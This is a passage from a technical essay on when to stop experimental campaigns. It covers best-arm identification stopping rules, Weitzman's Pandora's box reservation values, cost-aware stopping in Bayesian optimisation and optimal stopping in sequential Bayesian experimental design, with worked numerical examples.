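The shares in step 3 make the weakest comparison as strong as possible, so close rivals get more samples than distant ones. For four options with success rates of 50, 45, 43 and 40 per cent, the ideal shares are about 42, 39, 14 and 6 per cent. The minimum in step 4 protects against a failure of UCB-E, in which an option that starts badly gets too few further samples to recover.

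Garivier and Kaufmann simulated this example 3,000 times with a permitted error of 10 per cent. Track-and-stop took 4,052 samples on average. An older method, which samples all surviving options equally and drops one when its confidence interval falls below the leader's, took 9,590. The older method needed only 4,516 when it used likelihood ratios to drop options, so most of the difference came from the stopping test. In another example, with five options at 30, 21, 20, 19 and 18 per cent, better sampling mattered more. The older method took 3,334 samples, or 3,078 with likelihood ratios, and track-and-stop took 1,406.

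The stopping test keeps the error at or below δ however the system chooses its samples, provided the results are independent draws from the assumed kind of distribution. A poor sampling rule makes the campaign longer, or even endless, but does not make its answer less reliable. One program could therefore choose the samples while a separate, much simpler one decides when to stop.

### What 44 samples can settle

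Suppose a laboratory compares two recipes whose results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It expects a gap of 0.5 between their means and samples each recipe 22 times. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/22), or about 0.30. The worse recipe comes out ahead only if chance shifts the difference by more than 0.5, or 1.66 standard deviations, which happens 4.9 per cent of the time.

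If the true gap is 0.25, a chance shift of only 0.83 standard deviations in the difference between the averages is enough to make the worse option look better, and the error rate is 20 per cent. The laboratory still takes 44 samples and names a winner. It might be suspicious if the averages are close, but it has no samples left in the budget for checking the result.

With a stopping rule the laboratory would keep sampling. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier discuss a rule for exactly this case, published by the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1970. The laboratory samples the recipes in pairs and stops after t samples in total if the difference between the two sums exceeds √(2tβ), where

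β = [(t + 1)/t] × log((t + 1)/(2δ))

After 44 samples, with δ at 5 per cent, one recipe's average would have to be 1.07 ahead of the other's. The last column of the table shows roughly where a campaign with average luck would meet this threshold.

| True gap | Error after 44 samples | Lowest possible average length with 5% error guaranteed at every gap | Length under Robbins's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
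| 2 | below one in a billion | 5 | about 12 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 21 | about 50 |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 85 | about 250 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 339 | about 1,200 |

A fixed budget sets the number of samples in advance but not the probability of a wrong answer, whereas a fixed error rate limits that probability and lets the number of samples vary. Halving the gap quadruples the minimum length of a campaign, because the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. Under Robbins's rule, the length grows a little faster than that because the threshold also rises.

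At the gap the laboratory planned for, any stopping rule with this guarantee needs at least 85 samples on average, while a fixed budget of 44 gives the same 5 per cent error. Wald's test, by contrast, took about half as many samples as a fixed budget.

The minimum comes from a theorem of Garivier and Kaufmann, and its derivation explains the difference. A rule that is reliable at every gap has to distinguish the true situation from the nearest one in which the other recipe is better. With a gap of 0.5, that situation has both means moved 0.25 towards each other, to the point where they cross. Each sample then adds an average of 0.25²/2, or 1/32, to the log-likelihood ratio. A 5 per cent error rate requires an average total of 2.65, the same figure as in Wald's test, so the minimum is 32 × 2.65, or about 85 samples on average.

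Suppose the laboratory knew both means and only had to find out which recipe had which. The alternative would be that the means are swapped, so each would have moved by 0.5. Doubling the distance quadruples the evidence per sample, so Wald's test would finish after about 21 samples on average, before allowing for overshoot. But if the gap was really 0.25, a laboratory using that test would choose the wrong recipe between 15 and 20 per cent of the time, nearly as often as with the fixed budget. The rule therefore needs the extra samples because it must be reliable at every gap, not because it allows early stopping.

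### Which version is harder?

Kaufmann and colleagues compared the fixed-budget and fixed-error-rate versions as the permitted error probability, δ, shrinks towards zero. The number of samples needed is then roughly a constant times log(1/δ), and they call the constant the problem's complexity. For two options with normally distributed results and unit variance, the complexity is 8/gap² in both versions, where the gap is the difference between the options' means, so neither version is harder.

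Error rates in ordinary practice are far from this limit. In the example with a gap of 0.5, the minimum average number of samples for a stopping rule is about twice the fixed budget at 5 per cent error. At an error rate of one in a million, the minimum average is 442 samples and the fixed budget is 362, a difference of 22 per cent. When Kaufmann and colleagues simulated two options, the stopping rule usually needed about twice as many samples as a fixed budget for the same actual error rate.

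An overcautious threshold can lengthen a campaign by more than that. With two options only 0.02 standard deviations apart, campaigns using Robbins's rule were about three times as long as those using rules with lower thresholds and comparable error. One of these rules replaces β with log((log t + 1)/δ). Kaufmann and colleagues came close to proving that this threshold is safe, and in their simulations the error rate stayed within the intended limit. In the example above, it would reduce the lengths from about 250 and 1,200 to about 150 and 640.

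For two options with yes-or-no results, they proved that fixed confidence is strictly harder than a fixed budget, even in the limit. With equal sampling and success rates of 50 and 70 per cent, their formulas give a difference of only about 1.5 per cent.

These comparisons favour the fixed budget in one respect, because they assume the laboratory happened to choose the right T. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict how well a fixed budget will perform without some idea of how difficult the problem is.

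In *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, Carpentier and Locatelli (2016) showed how many more samples a fixed-budget strategy can need when it doesn't know the problem's difficulty in advance. They measured difficulty by H, the sum of 1/gap² over all the options that are not the best. With fixed confidence, a system needs on the order of H × log(1/δ) samples when δ is small, and it doesn't have to know H. With a fixed budget, they proved that any strategy that doesn't know H needs on the order of H × log(K) × log(1/δ) samples on at least one problem, where K is the number of options. Many researchers had assumed that the fixed-budget setting didn't require the extra log(K) factor.

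The proof uses K related problems. All the options start with success rates of one half or a little less, and each problem raises a different option above one half. The problems differ in difficulty, and a fixed-budget system must divide its samples without knowing which one it faces. No division does as well on every problem as that problem's difficulty would allow, even if the system has a complete description of all K problems. A system with a stopping rule avoids this penalty because it can run longer when the problem is hard.

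The factor log(K) is 2.3 for ten options and 4.6 for a hundred, but the constants in the proof are so loose that these numbers show only how the required budget grows with the number of options. Successive rejects comes within a constant factor of this limit, so no algorithm can improve on its worst case by more than that factor. Carpentier and Locatelli's result concerns the hardest problem for each strategy, and a laboratory may well face an easier one.

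A fixed-budget task does not always have a complexity, meaning a best possible rate that a single algorithm achieves on every problem. Fixed confidence has one, and track-and-stop achieves it. Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, proved that if a fixed-budget task has a complexity, it must equal the rate of the best fixed split of the samples, chosen by someone who already knows the means. He then showed that for two options with yes-or-no results, no single algorithm achieves this rate on every problem, and an algorithm that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

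The two versions differ because the average length of a run at a fixed error rate depends mostly on typical runs, in which the system's estimates soon become accurate and lead it to the right split of trials, whereas the error rate under a fixed budget depends on the rare runs in which an adaptive system responds to misleading data.

For bell-curve results with more than two options, Degenne's proof applied only when there were at least e^(80/3) options, about 380 billion. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2026) extends the negative result to three or more options and to a much wider family of distributions. For every algorithm there is a problem with K options on which, in the limit of small errors, it needs at least 1 + log(K)/8 times as many samples as the ideal split. This is 14 per cent more for three options and 58 per cent more for a hundred. A complexity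 does exist for the exceptional case of two bell-curve options.

*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that turns any fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one that needs about the same number of samples, up to logarithmic factors. This result is compatible with Carpentier and Locatelli's penalty, which is itself a logarithmic factor. The procedure also covers problems in which sampling one option gives information about others, and it improves the best known guarantees for several of them.

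For a laboratory with a handful of options, a wrong guess about the gap matters more than any of these differences. If the laboratory plans for a gap of 0.5 and the true gap is 0.25, its fixed budget will be a quarter of the size it needs to be.

### Near-ties

The stopping rule needs a very large number of samples when the best two options are almost equal. With a gap of 0.01 in the two-recipe example, any rule that guarantees 5 per cent error needs more than 200,000 samples on average. If the recipes are exactly equal, at least nine in ten campaigns using Robbins's rule or track-and-stop never end, because the error guarantee limits the chance of stopping in favour of each recipe to 5 per cent.

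*Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) modifies track-and-stop to handle ties, but the user has to know in advance how many options are tied for best. A laboratory is more likely to know how small a difference it can ignore. It can then ask for any option within that tolerance of the best, a relaxation that Kaufmann and colleagues also describe, so it no longer has to resolve near-ties.

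A hard cap on samples also guarantees an end, but it has to be high. If the laboratory capped Robbins's rule at 44 samples and the gap was 0.5, more than nine campaigns in ten would reach the cap without an answer. To set a sensible cap or tolerance, the laboratory needs some idea of what a better recipe is worth and what a sample costs, and neither version of the problem includes those quantities.

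## Paying for each trial: Pandora's box and Bayesian optimisation

A laboratory that knows what a trial costs and what a better result would be worth can calculate when to stop testing. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a simple version of this problem in the 1970s. Computer scientists have recently adapted his solution to Bayesian optimisation, a common method of choosing experiments, but the adapted rule is no longer provably optimal.

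*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher called Pandora who has a set of closed boxes, each containing a prize. For each box, she knows how likely each size of prize is, but not which one is inside. She opens the boxes one at a time, in any order, paying a fee for each, and keeps only the largest prize she has found when she stops. The boxes could stand for recipes with unknown yields or, in Weitzman's own example, rival technologies for making the same product.

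### The reservation value

Suppose Pandora's best prize so far is worth y, and she is considering a box that costs c to open. If the new prize X is larger than y, she gains X − y. Otherwise she gains nothing. Her expected gain is the average of max(X − y, 0), which shrinks as y grows. The box's reservation value, σ, is the value of y at which this gain exactly covers the fee:

E[max(X − σ, 0)] = c

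where E means the average over the possible prizes. If her best prize is worth less than σ, the box is worth opening.

Weitzman proved that Pandora cannot do better than to follow two rules:

- if she opens another box, choose the closed box with the highest σ
- stop once the best prize so far is at least as large as the σ of every closed box

The stopping rule is easy to justify. If her best prize is at least as large as every remaining σ, no single box is worth its fee. Opening one anyway can't lower her best prize, so it can't make the other boxes more attractive, and opening several isn't worthwhile either. If some box has a σ above her best prize, opening that box and then stopping is better than stopping now. The ordering rule needs a longer proof.

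### Stopping at 0.8 or opening six boxes

Suppose Pandora has an unlimited supply of identical boxes. Each prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each box costs 0.02 to open. The chance that a prize beats σ is 1 − σ, and a prize that beats it does so by (1 − σ)/2 on average. Therefore

(1 − σ)²/2 = 0.02, so σ = 1 − √0.04 = 0.8

Pandora opens boxes until she finds a prize of at least 0.8. One box in five holds such a prize, so on average she opens 5 and pays 0.10 in total. The prize she keeps is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1, so it averages 0.9. Subtracting the 0.10 she pays gives an expected net value of 0.8.

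The net value of the search equals σ, and Weitzman noted that this is true of any endless supply of identical boxes. Call this value V. After opening a box, Pandora can keep the prize X or continue searching, which is again worth V, so V must equal the average of max(X, V) minus the fee. This is the equation for σ in another form, so V equals σ.

If she has to fix the number of boxes in advance, the largest of n prizes averages n/(n + 1), and the net value is n/(n + 1) − 0.02n:

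- 5 boxes: 0.833 − 0.10 = 0.733
- 6 boxes: 0.857 − 0.12 = 0.737
- 7 boxes: 0.875 − 0.14 = 0.735

The best fixed budget is therefore 6 boxes, worth about 0.737. The stopping rule opens fewer boxes on average and still keeps a larger prize, because it can stop early after a lucky start and continue after an unlucky one. With a hard cap of six boxes, the rule could still stop early but could not continue past the sixth box.

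| Arrangement | Average boxes opened | Average prize kept | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 boxes | 6 | 0.857 | 0.737 |
| Stop at 0.8, hard cap of 6 | 3.7 | 0.844 | 0.770 |
| Stop at 0.8, no cap | 5 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

Each freedom accounts for about half of the advantage. Without a cap, Pandora opens more than six boxes about a quarter of the time. A cap of 20 boxes would reduce her advantage by less than 0.001.

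*Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) describes a newer proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that provides a quick way to check the middle row. They replace the problem with one in which opening boxes is free but each prize is capped at its box's σ. With six boxes, the largest capped prize averages 0.8 − 0.8⁷/7, or 0.770.

The threshold stays at 0.8 however few boxes remain, whereas the best boundaries for Wald's test move closer together as a cap approaches.

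As the fee falls, σ = 1 − √(2c) rises towards 1. If each box costs 0.0002, a hundredth of the original fee, σ is 0.98 and Pandora opens 50 boxes on average. That is ten times as many as at the original fee, but she spends a tenth as much in total. The best fixed number of boxes at the lower fee is 70, which is worth 0.972, compared with 0.98 for her stopping rule. When the fee is zero, σ is 1, no prize ever reaches it, and the search never ends, so in this model a system that treats its experiments as free has no reason to stop.

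### What makes the shortcut work

The standard way to solve this problem is to work backwards from the end, calculating the value of continuing from every situation Pandora could reach. With 20 different boxes there are more than a million sets of closed boxes, and she could reach each one with many different best prizes. Weitzman's rule needs only 20 numbers, one σ for each box, which software can calculate before the first trial. After each trial, the software compares the best prize so far with the highest remaining σ. It stops optimally without simulating the future, which complicates any argument that a system must be planning if it puts a value on continuing.

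The reservation values also give the right order when the obvious choice is wrong. In Weitzman's example, an organisation can develop two technologies for the same purpose:

- Alpha costs 15 and will save 100 or 55, with equal probability.
- Omega costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing.

Without the delays and interest in his version, alpha alone is worth 62.5 on average and omega alone only 28. But omega has the higher σ, at 140 compared with alpha's 70, and starting with omega is worth 78, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. This is because success with omega makes alpha unnecessary, whereas omega is worth trying even after alpha's best result.

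When every success is worth the same amount R, a box with success probability p has σ = R − c/p. This is always below R, so the search should end at the first success, as the A-Lab's campaigns did. It should also end without a success if every remaining recipe has a success probability below c/R, but the A-Lab's rule did not include this condition.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The boxes must be independent, so that opening one reveals nothing about the others, and Pandora must know the distribution of prizes in each. She must be able to return to an earlier prize, and her choices must not restrict what she can do later. If she could open only one of the two technologies, for example, alpha would be the better choice despite its lower σ. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that both the order and the stopping rule can change if the searcher may take a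 box without opening it.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, since the experiments in a campaign usually inform one another. Suppose all the boxes come from one of two factories, with equal probability. One makes prizes between 0 and 1, the other between 0 and 0.5, and each box costs 0.02 to open. Pandora opens three boxes, and the best prize is 0.45. Because no prize was above 0.5, the probability that the boxes come from the better factory falls to 1/9. Opening one more box and then stopping would improve her best prize by 0.019 on average, which is less than the cost of opening it, so a one-step comparison favours stopping now.

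But there is a 1 in 18 chance that the next prize is above 0.5. She would then know that the boxes come from the better factory, and it would be worthwhile to keep searching for a prize of at least 0.8. With this possibility included, the next box is worth at least 0.024, so she should open it. The one-step comparison leaves out the value of what she might learn about the other boxes.

Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that the reservation-price rule remains optimal for a large class of learning processes. Weitzman thought the best strategy for correlated boxes could be very complicated, though he expected something like his rule to remain part of it.

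### Stopping rules in Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings of a process that is expensive to test, such as the temperature and ingredients of a reaction or the hyperparameters of a machine-learning model, such as its learning rate. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, uses the results so far to predict the result at every untested setting, with a margin of uncertainty. An acquisition function then scores the untested settings and picks the next one. A common choice is expected improvement, the average of max(X − y, 0), which is also the left-hand side of Weitzman's equation. The "boxes" are correlated here, since each result changes the predictions for similar settings.

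Most users fix the length of a run in advance. The review *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) reported that people set a running time beforehand "nearly exclusively in practice", and Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, still describe a fixed budget as the prevailing approach. Others stop when the best result has not changed for, say, ten tests.

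Newer rules are based on an estimate of regret, the gap between the best setting found and the best that exists. In *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021) use a model that gives each setting a range of plausible errors. They take the lowest upper end of these ranges among the tested settings and subtract the lowest lower end among all settings. If the ranges are right, regret is no larger than this difference. The campaign ends when the difference falls below the statistical error of the measurements, because a smaller improvement might not carry over to new data.

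Makarova and colleagues also tested the rule with user-set tolerances, on four datasets with 50 runs each. With a tolerance of 0.01, all 200 runs stopped early, but 41 had a true regret above the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, 112 runs stopped early, and 12 of those had a true regret above the tolerance. They also found cases in which continued tuning made performance on new data worse, so a fixed budget can be too large even when computing is free.

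*Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) lets the user choose a tolerance ε and a risk δ. The campaign ends when, according to the model, some setting's value is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. To estimate that probability, the software generates up to a thousand complete functions that fit the results so far, finds the best value of each, and counts how often the candidate setting is within ε of it. This takes far more computation than Pandora's comparison, but it doesn't simulate the rest of the campaign.

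When the model was correct, Wilson's rule met its 95 per cent target, but it did not save many tests. On one set of six-dimensional problems, the typical run found a good enough setting after 40 tests but stopped only after 134, because the extra tests were needed to confirm that nothing much better existed. The best fixed budget, which Wilson chose with hindsight, was 124 tests. The rule's main benefit is that nobody has to guess this budget in advance.

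Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on regret for one acquisition function and stop testing when the bound falls below ε. Their bound is about 30 per cent tighter than the earlier one in the cases they report, but it is still very conservative. On one set of six-dimensional problems, runs found a good enough setting after about 10 tests on average but did not stop until 483, out of a maximum of 512.

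### A rule that includes the price

None of these regret rules takes into account whether an improvement is worth its cost. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adapts Weitzman's rule to do so. After each test, the software updates the model and recalculates a reservation value for every untested setting. It stops when the best result so far is at least as good as every reservation value, which is equivalent to stopping when no untested setting's expected improvement exceeds its cost. People have to express costs and results in the same units, for example by deciding that an extra 0.01 of accuracy is worth 1,000 seconds of computing.

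They measure success by cost-adjusted regret, which is the remaining regret plus the total cost of the tests. They prove that the average cost-adjusted regret is no higher than it would be if the campaign ended after its first test. This holds when the acquisition function is either the reservation value or expected improvement per unit of cost. With either function, every test before the stop has an expected improvement at least as large as its cost, so on average the total cost cannot exceed the total improvement.

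The guarantee is weak. For the boxes above, it guarantees only the value of opening one box, 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48, while a fixed budget of six gives 0.737. It can't be stronger in general, because stopping after the first test is best when tests are expensive enough. The rule also uses the one-step comparison that failed in the two-factory example, so it can stop too early for the same reason.

Xie and colleagues tested it on three kinds of problem:

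- random functions with one or eight dimensions, with costs that were uniform or varied across the settings
- LCBench, which holds results for 2,000 neural-network configurations on each of 35 datasets
- NATS-Bench, which holds results for 32,768 network designs on three image datasets

They ran each test with 50 random seeds and compared seven stopping rules, including Makarova's, Wilson's and two rules of thumb. They also calculated the result of stopping each run at its best moment, chosen in hindsight.

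On the eight-dimensional random functions, the new rule nearly matched this hindsight result under all three cost patterns. In the one-dimensional test with the lowest trial costs, stopping at once gave an average cost-adjusted regret of 0.69, much higher than under any other rule, so the guarantee is little help in judging the method's performance there.

The results on real machine-learning tasks were more mixed. Depending on the cost level and acquisition function, the rule came first among the seven on 20 to 40 per cent of the LCBench datasets and in the top three on 60 to 80 per cent. If all seven were equally good, those figures would be about 14 and 43 per cent. At the main cost level on NATS-Bench, both rules of thumb, one of which stops after five tests without an improvement, did better than it on two of the three datasets.

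With its matching acquisition functions, the new rule stopped before the cap of 200 tests in 584 of 600 runs across six datasets. Makarova's rule reached the cap in 585 of 600, but Xie and colleagues gave it a fixed threshold of 0.01 instead of the measurement error that Makarova and colleagues recommend. When they paired the new rule with an acquisition function that ignores cost, all 300 runs reached the cap, so the rule can't be added to just any method of choosing tests.

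### Wrong prices and wrong models

Pandora's stopping rule still does well if she misjudges the cost of a box. If she thinks each box costs 0.005 when it costs 0.02, she sets her threshold at 0.9, opens 10 boxes on average, and ends with 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. If she thinks each costs 0.08, she sets it at 0.6, opens 2.5 on average, and ends with 0.80 − 0.05, also 0.75. A fourfold error in either direction loses only 0.05 and still beats the best fixed budget. Someone who used the same wrong costs to choose a fixed budget would open 13 boxes or 3, and end with about 0.67 or 0.69.

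A wrong distribution can do much more damage. If no prize is actually larger than 0.75, a threshold of 0.8 keeps Pandora searching forever.

In Bayesian optimisation, a wrong model often causes the opposite problem: the campaign stops too soon. The software has to estimate from the data how quickly results vary between settings. If the estimate is too low, a few tests seem to rule out any better setting elsewhere. Wang and colleagues compared runs in which the software was given the true model parameters with runs in which it had to estimate them. The table gives their results for six-dimensional problems at the lower of two noise levels, with a target of 95 per cent success.

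| Rule | Known parameters: average tests | Success | Estimated parameters: average tests | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 14 | 96% | 8 | 20% |
| Makarova and colleagues | 40 | 100% | 10 | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | 483 | 100% | 124 | 72% |
| Fixed budget | 512 | 100% | 512 | 100% |

Wilson's and Makarova's rules lost most of their reliability when the software had to estimate the parameters. The caution that made Wang's rule so slow also partly protected it from this loss. The comparison disadvantages the other two rules, because each run began with only five tests and a rule could stop it almost immediately. In their tuning experiments, Makarova and colleagues wait for 20 tests before allowing a stop, a minimum that would have prevented most of these early stops.

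Waiting longer does not always help. On a standard six-dimensional test function, Wilson found that in a third of runs the model overestimated the function's smoothness and the search settled on a value of −3.20, above the true minimum of −3.32. No stopping rule could have made those runs succeed, because they never found a good enough setting within the limit.

The cost-aware rule has similar weaknesses. Xie and colleagues forbid stopping during the first 20 tests, while the model's parameters are still unstable. In eight dimensions they also average the stopping signal over 20 tests, because the software can miss the best untested setting and wrongly indicate that nothing is worth testing. In one run, averaging delayed stopping from 24 tests to 119 and lowered the cost-adjusted regret from 4.04 to 2.78. These additions help, but the proof doesn't cover them, since they can force the system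 to run tests that aren't worth their cost.

Even when the model is accurate, it may predict the wrong quantity. In the LCBench experiments, the software optimised performance on validation data, but Xie and colleagues scored it on separate test data. Of the 20 best configurations by validation, 84 per cent were also among the 20 best by test on the datasets where their rule did well, compared with 36 per cent on those where it did badly. They do not claim that this mismatch caused the poor results.

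Errors in estimated costs also affected the results. Xie and colleagues predicted each network's training time from its size. When they scored the same runs on one dataset by actual training time, their stopping rule fell from first place to third with one acquisition function and from first to second with the other. On another dataset, the rule did worse than stopping immediately when the software had to learn the costs as it went.

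Wilson recommends more cautious assumptions about smoothness and a large fixed budget as a backstop. The budget eventually ends a campaign if the model keeps predicting that another trial is worthwhile, but it can't help a campaign that has already stopped too early.

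## Learning what to measure and when to stop together

The cost-aware rule of Xie and colleagues compares the benefit of one more test with its cost, so it can miss an experiment that is useful only because of what later experiments gain from it. A system that plans a whole campaign can count those later gains, but people usually set the number of experiments in advance. Chen Cheng and Xun Huan, engineers at the University of Michigan, trained a system that decides both what to measure and when to stop, taking each decision into account when making the other.

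Their work belongs to Bayesian experimental design, which aims to learn an unknown quantity rather than find the best option. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied a measure of information to the design of experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. Researchers in the field still rank experiments by expected information gain.

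### Planning for a known number of experiments

Such campaigns are usually greedy. After each result, the software updates the posterior and searches for the experiment with the highest expected information gain, which takes a lot of computing between experiments.

Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, moved the computing to before the campaign by training a neural network that takes the measurements and results so far and outputs the next measurement. During training, a program draws a possible true answer from the prior, lets the network run a complete simulated campaign, and adjusts the network to increase the total information gained. Training takes the number of experiments, T, as an input. In three tests, T was 30 sensor readings, 20 survey questions and four observations of an epidemic.

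In the sensor test, the network had to locate two hidden signal sources. It searched in a spiral until it detected a strong signal, then took several readings close together. Its total expected information gain was at least 10.9, compared with about 8.9 for the best list of 30 positions chosen beforehand. It made all 30 decisions in about 0.05 seconds, while a method that recalculated between readings took two and a half hours.

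A network trained on whole campaigns can learn to plan, and its plans depend on the number of measurements, T. Foster and colleagues give the example of placing two breakpoints on a line to make the segments as even as possible. A greedy system puts the first at 1/2 and the second at 1/4 or 3/4, while a planner that knows there will be two puts them at 1/3 and 2/3. If the campaign ended after one breakpoint, however, 1/3 would be worse than 1/2. The best first measurement therefore depends on when the campaign will end, and the measurements also affect when it is best to stop.

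Foster and colleagues recognise that people may not know beforehand how many experiments they will run. They ran the 30-step network for other numbers of steps, and it still beat the alternatives. However, the network can only propose another measurement, so a person had to choose how many steps to run.

Later systems of this type are more flexible in other ways. *Step-DAD*, by Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, updates the network as data come in during the campaign. In *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods cannot adapt to budget limits and varying costs. They combine a network trained beforehand with several steps of lookahead during the campaign.

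### Adding the choice to stop

Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, add the missing choice. They mention one earlier case, a 2002 design for drug trials with a "terminator" action, which worked only for small problems with a short list of possible actions. Their version has these parts:

- The **state** is everything the next decision may depend on. It includes the record of measurements and results, which determines the posterior, and any relevant physical facts, such as where a sensor is.
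- The **design policy** maps the state to the next experiment.
- The **stopping policy** maps the state to "stop" or "continue".
- The **information reward** measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior.
- The **cost** of each experiment is subtracted from the reward, in the same units.
- A **hard cap**, N, limits the number of experiments.

The information reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(posterior/prior) with each possible answer weighted by its posterior probability. It is zero if the results leave the probabilities unchanged and positive otherwise, even when a surprising result makes the laboratory less certain than before. But its average over all the results an experiment might give equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

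### Working back from the cap

Let Sₖ be the value of stopping after k experiments, which is the information gained so far minus the costs so far. Let Vₖ be the value of being in that position and acting well from then on. At the cap there is nothing left to decide, so

V_N = S_N

At any earlier point, the continuation value Cₖ is the average of Vₖ₊₁ over the possible results of the next experiment. The system can take either value, so

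Vₖ = max(Sₖ, Cₖ)

and it should stop when Sₖ ≥ Cₖ. Starting from the cap, these equations give the value at N − 1, then at N − 2, and so on back to the start.

Cheng and Huan prove that, for a given design policy, no stopping policy does better than choosing whichever has the higher value, stopping or continuing. With one experiment left, this choice is clearly optimal. One step earlier, no other policy is worth more from the next step onwards, so continuing is worth at least as much under this policy as under any other. Choosing the higher value is therefore optimal there too, and the same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the first decision.

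Past gains and costs appear in both Sₖ and Cₖ, so subtracting them from both leaves the decision unchanged. The system then only has to check whether continuing has a value above zero. Cheng and Huan prove that counting past gains and costs is equivalent to leaving them out.

The earlier recipe example shows how the recursion works. The laboratory gives the compound a 50 per cent chance of being within reach, and if it is, each recipe has a 40 per cent chance of working. Suppose that each recipe tried carries a penalty of 0.2 bits and that the cap is five recipes. A single success settles whether the compound is within reach, so the campaign ends there. The table covers the cases in which every recipe so far has failed.

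| Failures so far | Chance that the compound is within reach | Expected gain from the next recipe (bits) | Value of continuing, after costs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.236 | 0.094 | continue |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.246 | 0.072 | continue |
| 2 | 26% | 0.230 | 0.030 | continue |
| 3 | 18% | 0.197 | −0.003 | stop |
| 4 | 11% | 0.157 | −0.043 | stop |

The calculation runs from the bottom row to the top. After three or four failures, another recipe would cost more than its expected gain. After two, the next recipe gains 0.230 and costs 0.2, and no further recipe would follow, so continuing is worth 0.030. After one failure, the next recipe is worth 0.046 after its cost, and there is an 85 per cent chance that it fails and leaves the laboratory with two failures, where continuing is worth 0.030. Continuing after one failure is therefore worth 0.046 plus 85 per cent of 0.030, or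 about 0.072.

The best policy is therefore to stop at the first success or after three failures. It uses about 2.5 recipes on average and is worth 0.094 bits. The best fixed budget is one recipe, worth 0.036 bits. Larger fixed budgets do worse because they keep using recipes after an early success.

Testing the first recipe is expected to yield slightly less information than the 0.24-bit penalty for each test, so a greedy one-step comparison would stop before the campaign began. The recursion continues because, if the first recipe fails, testing the second is expected to yield slightly more than the penalty. The advantage of continuing is only about a thousandth of a bit, so the greedy mistake is harmless in this example.

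### An example where the best length is fixed

Cheng and Huan first test their method on a problem with an exact solution. A laboratory wants to learn a number θ. Each measurement returns θ multiplied by a setting between 0.1 and 3 that the laboratory chooses, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Before the campaign, its uncertainty about θ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.

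A larger setting makes the signal stronger against the same noise, so the best setting is always 3. The uncertainty remains a bell curve throughout, and after n measurements its variance satisfies

1/variance = 1/9 + 9n

The expected information gain is half the logarithm of the old variance divided by the new one:

½ × log(9 × (1/9 + 9n)) = ½ × log(1 + 81n)

Cheng and Huan use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The table shows the formula's values after subtracting each of their three penalties, with the best value for each penalty in bold.

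| Measurements | No cost | 0.25 each | 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.203 | 1.953 | **1.703** |
| 2 | 2.547 | **2.047** | 1.547 |
| 3 | 2.749 | 1.999 | 1.249 |
| 4 | **2.892** | 1.892 | 0.892 |

With no cost, the laboratory should run to the cap, whatever the cap is. At a cost of 0.25 it should stop after two measurements, and at 0.5 after one.

For a bell curve, a minimum information gain in nats can be converted into a reduction in standard deviation. If the minimum is 0.5 nats, an experiment is worthwhile on its own only if it is expected to cut the standard deviation by at least 39 per cent. If the minimum is 0.25 nats, the expected cut must be at least 22 per cent. The first measurement cuts it by 89 per cent, the second by 29 and the third by 18. The second is therefore worth making at a minimum of 0.25 nats but not at 0.5, and the third is not worth making at either.

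In these calculations, a result changes the laboratory's best guess about θ, but the remaining uncertainty depends only on the settings and the number of measurements. Every possible result leaves the same amount to learn, so no result can be a reason to stop early or carry on. The best adaptive rule is therefore to take a fixed number of measurements, which the laboratory can calculate before the first one. In the recipe example, by contrast, a success leaves nothing to learn and a failure leaves a good deal, so it is useful to be able to respond to each result.

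A stopping rule that responded to the results would do worse here. Cheng and Huan criticise rules that end a campaign when the accumulated reward passes a set level. They illustrate the problem with three simulated runs of six experiments and a threshold of 1.8. The first run crosses the threshold after one experiment and misses higher rewards at the second and third. The second never crosses it and continues past its best point. The third stops near its best point, but only by luck.

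The criticism that threshold rules are myopic is fair for thresholds picked by hand, but it doesn't apply to all thresholds. Wald's boundaries and Weitzman's reservation values, for example, reflect the value of continuing when the conditions of their theorems hold.

### When information costs nothing

The first column of the table is an instance of a general result. When the reward measures only information and experiments carry no penalty, the expected reward after one more experiment equals the reward so far plus the expected divergence between the new posterior and the old one. A divergence is never negative, so another experiment never lowers the expected reward. The system should therefore continue to the cap as long as some experiment is expected to yield information.

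In the measurement example, each doubling of the number of measurements adds about 0.35 nats, however many the laboratory has already made. The best number is roughly 1/(2 × penalty per measurement), which is 50 measurements at a penalty of 0.01 and 500 at a penalty of 0.001. With no penalty there is no best number, and only the cap ends the campaign.

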